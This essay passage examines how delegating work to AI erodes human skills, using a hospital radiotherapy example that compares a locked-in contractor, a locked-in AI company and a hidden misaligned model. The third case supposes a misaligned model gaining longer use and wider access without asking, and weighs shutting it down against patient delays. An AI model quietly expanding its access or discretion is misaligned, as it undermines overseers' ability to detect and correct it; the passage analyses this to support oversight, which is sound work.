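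*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which skills collapse once AI passes a certain level of capability. It predicts that a society that delegated its work for ten years would need centuries of practice to recover. But the paper notes that current evidence supports only the rates at which skills fade, not the existence of the threshold. A more useful result is that perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable, because they never practise. The paper proposes regular "fire drills" without AI as a remedy.

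These studies test individuals over hours or months, so they don't measure the skill an organisation loses when it stops hiring and training people. HMRC's experience is better evidence of how that loss happens, though it comes from one department and a human supplier.

### One hospital, three suppliers

Suppose a hospital uses outside software to plan radiotherapy for 40 new patients a week, and its own staff can still plan ten by hand. In each of the following cases, a different party holds the power, though the situation looks the same to staff on the ward.

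| | Locked-in contractor | Locked-in AI company | Misaligned model in a well-behaved company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make demands | The contractor | The AI company | Nobody, unless the model reveals itself |
| What they can get | Higher fees or a longer contract | Higher fees, new terms or a change of model | Longer use and wider access for the model, without asking |
| Who can stop it | The hospital, perhaps with a court's help | The hospital, by changing supplier, or a regulator | The company, the hospital or a regulator |
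| What stands in the way | No replacement is ready | The hospital has to test and approve another model | Nobody knows of the fault, or the substitutes may share it |

The contractor can ask for more money at renewal, and the hospital can see exactly what the contractor is asking for. If the contractor threatens to stop work, a court may hold it to its contract. When the hospital leaves the contractor, it may be able to hire some of the contractor's planners.

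The AI company can also raise its price or withdraw the model at short notice. The hospital cannot hire the model, but it may be able to test a rival company's model within weeks. As the Pentagon found, the model may be easy to swap, but the work people have built around it can take months to replace. The company still has reason to behave well because it wants to keep its other customers.

In the third case, the company charges a fair price and would help the hospital leave. Everyone with legal authority over the model supports the hospital. The model makes no demands, but because it has worked well, the hospital lets it choose which patients' plans a specialist checks. Somebody would have to notice a problem before the hospital had a reason to leave. Hospital staff in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) found that seeing colleagues override an AI's suggestions and explain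 why made them more alert to their own hasty approvals. A record of overrides and the reasons for them might also reveal a pattern of problems.

Suppose the company then tells the hospital that there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is misaligned, and offers to switch it off that day. Testing another company's model would take six weeks. Until then the hospital could plan treatment for only ten patients a week, so 180 people would have to wait or go elsewhere. The managers must weigh a certain delay for those patients against a possible harm that nobody has measured, and they might reasonably ask for more evidence before switching anything off. The company might also hesitate if its engineers were using the same model to investigate the fault. If the hospital had kept enough planners to treat 25 patients a week, the number affected would fall to 90, and the managers could act on a weaker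 suspicion.
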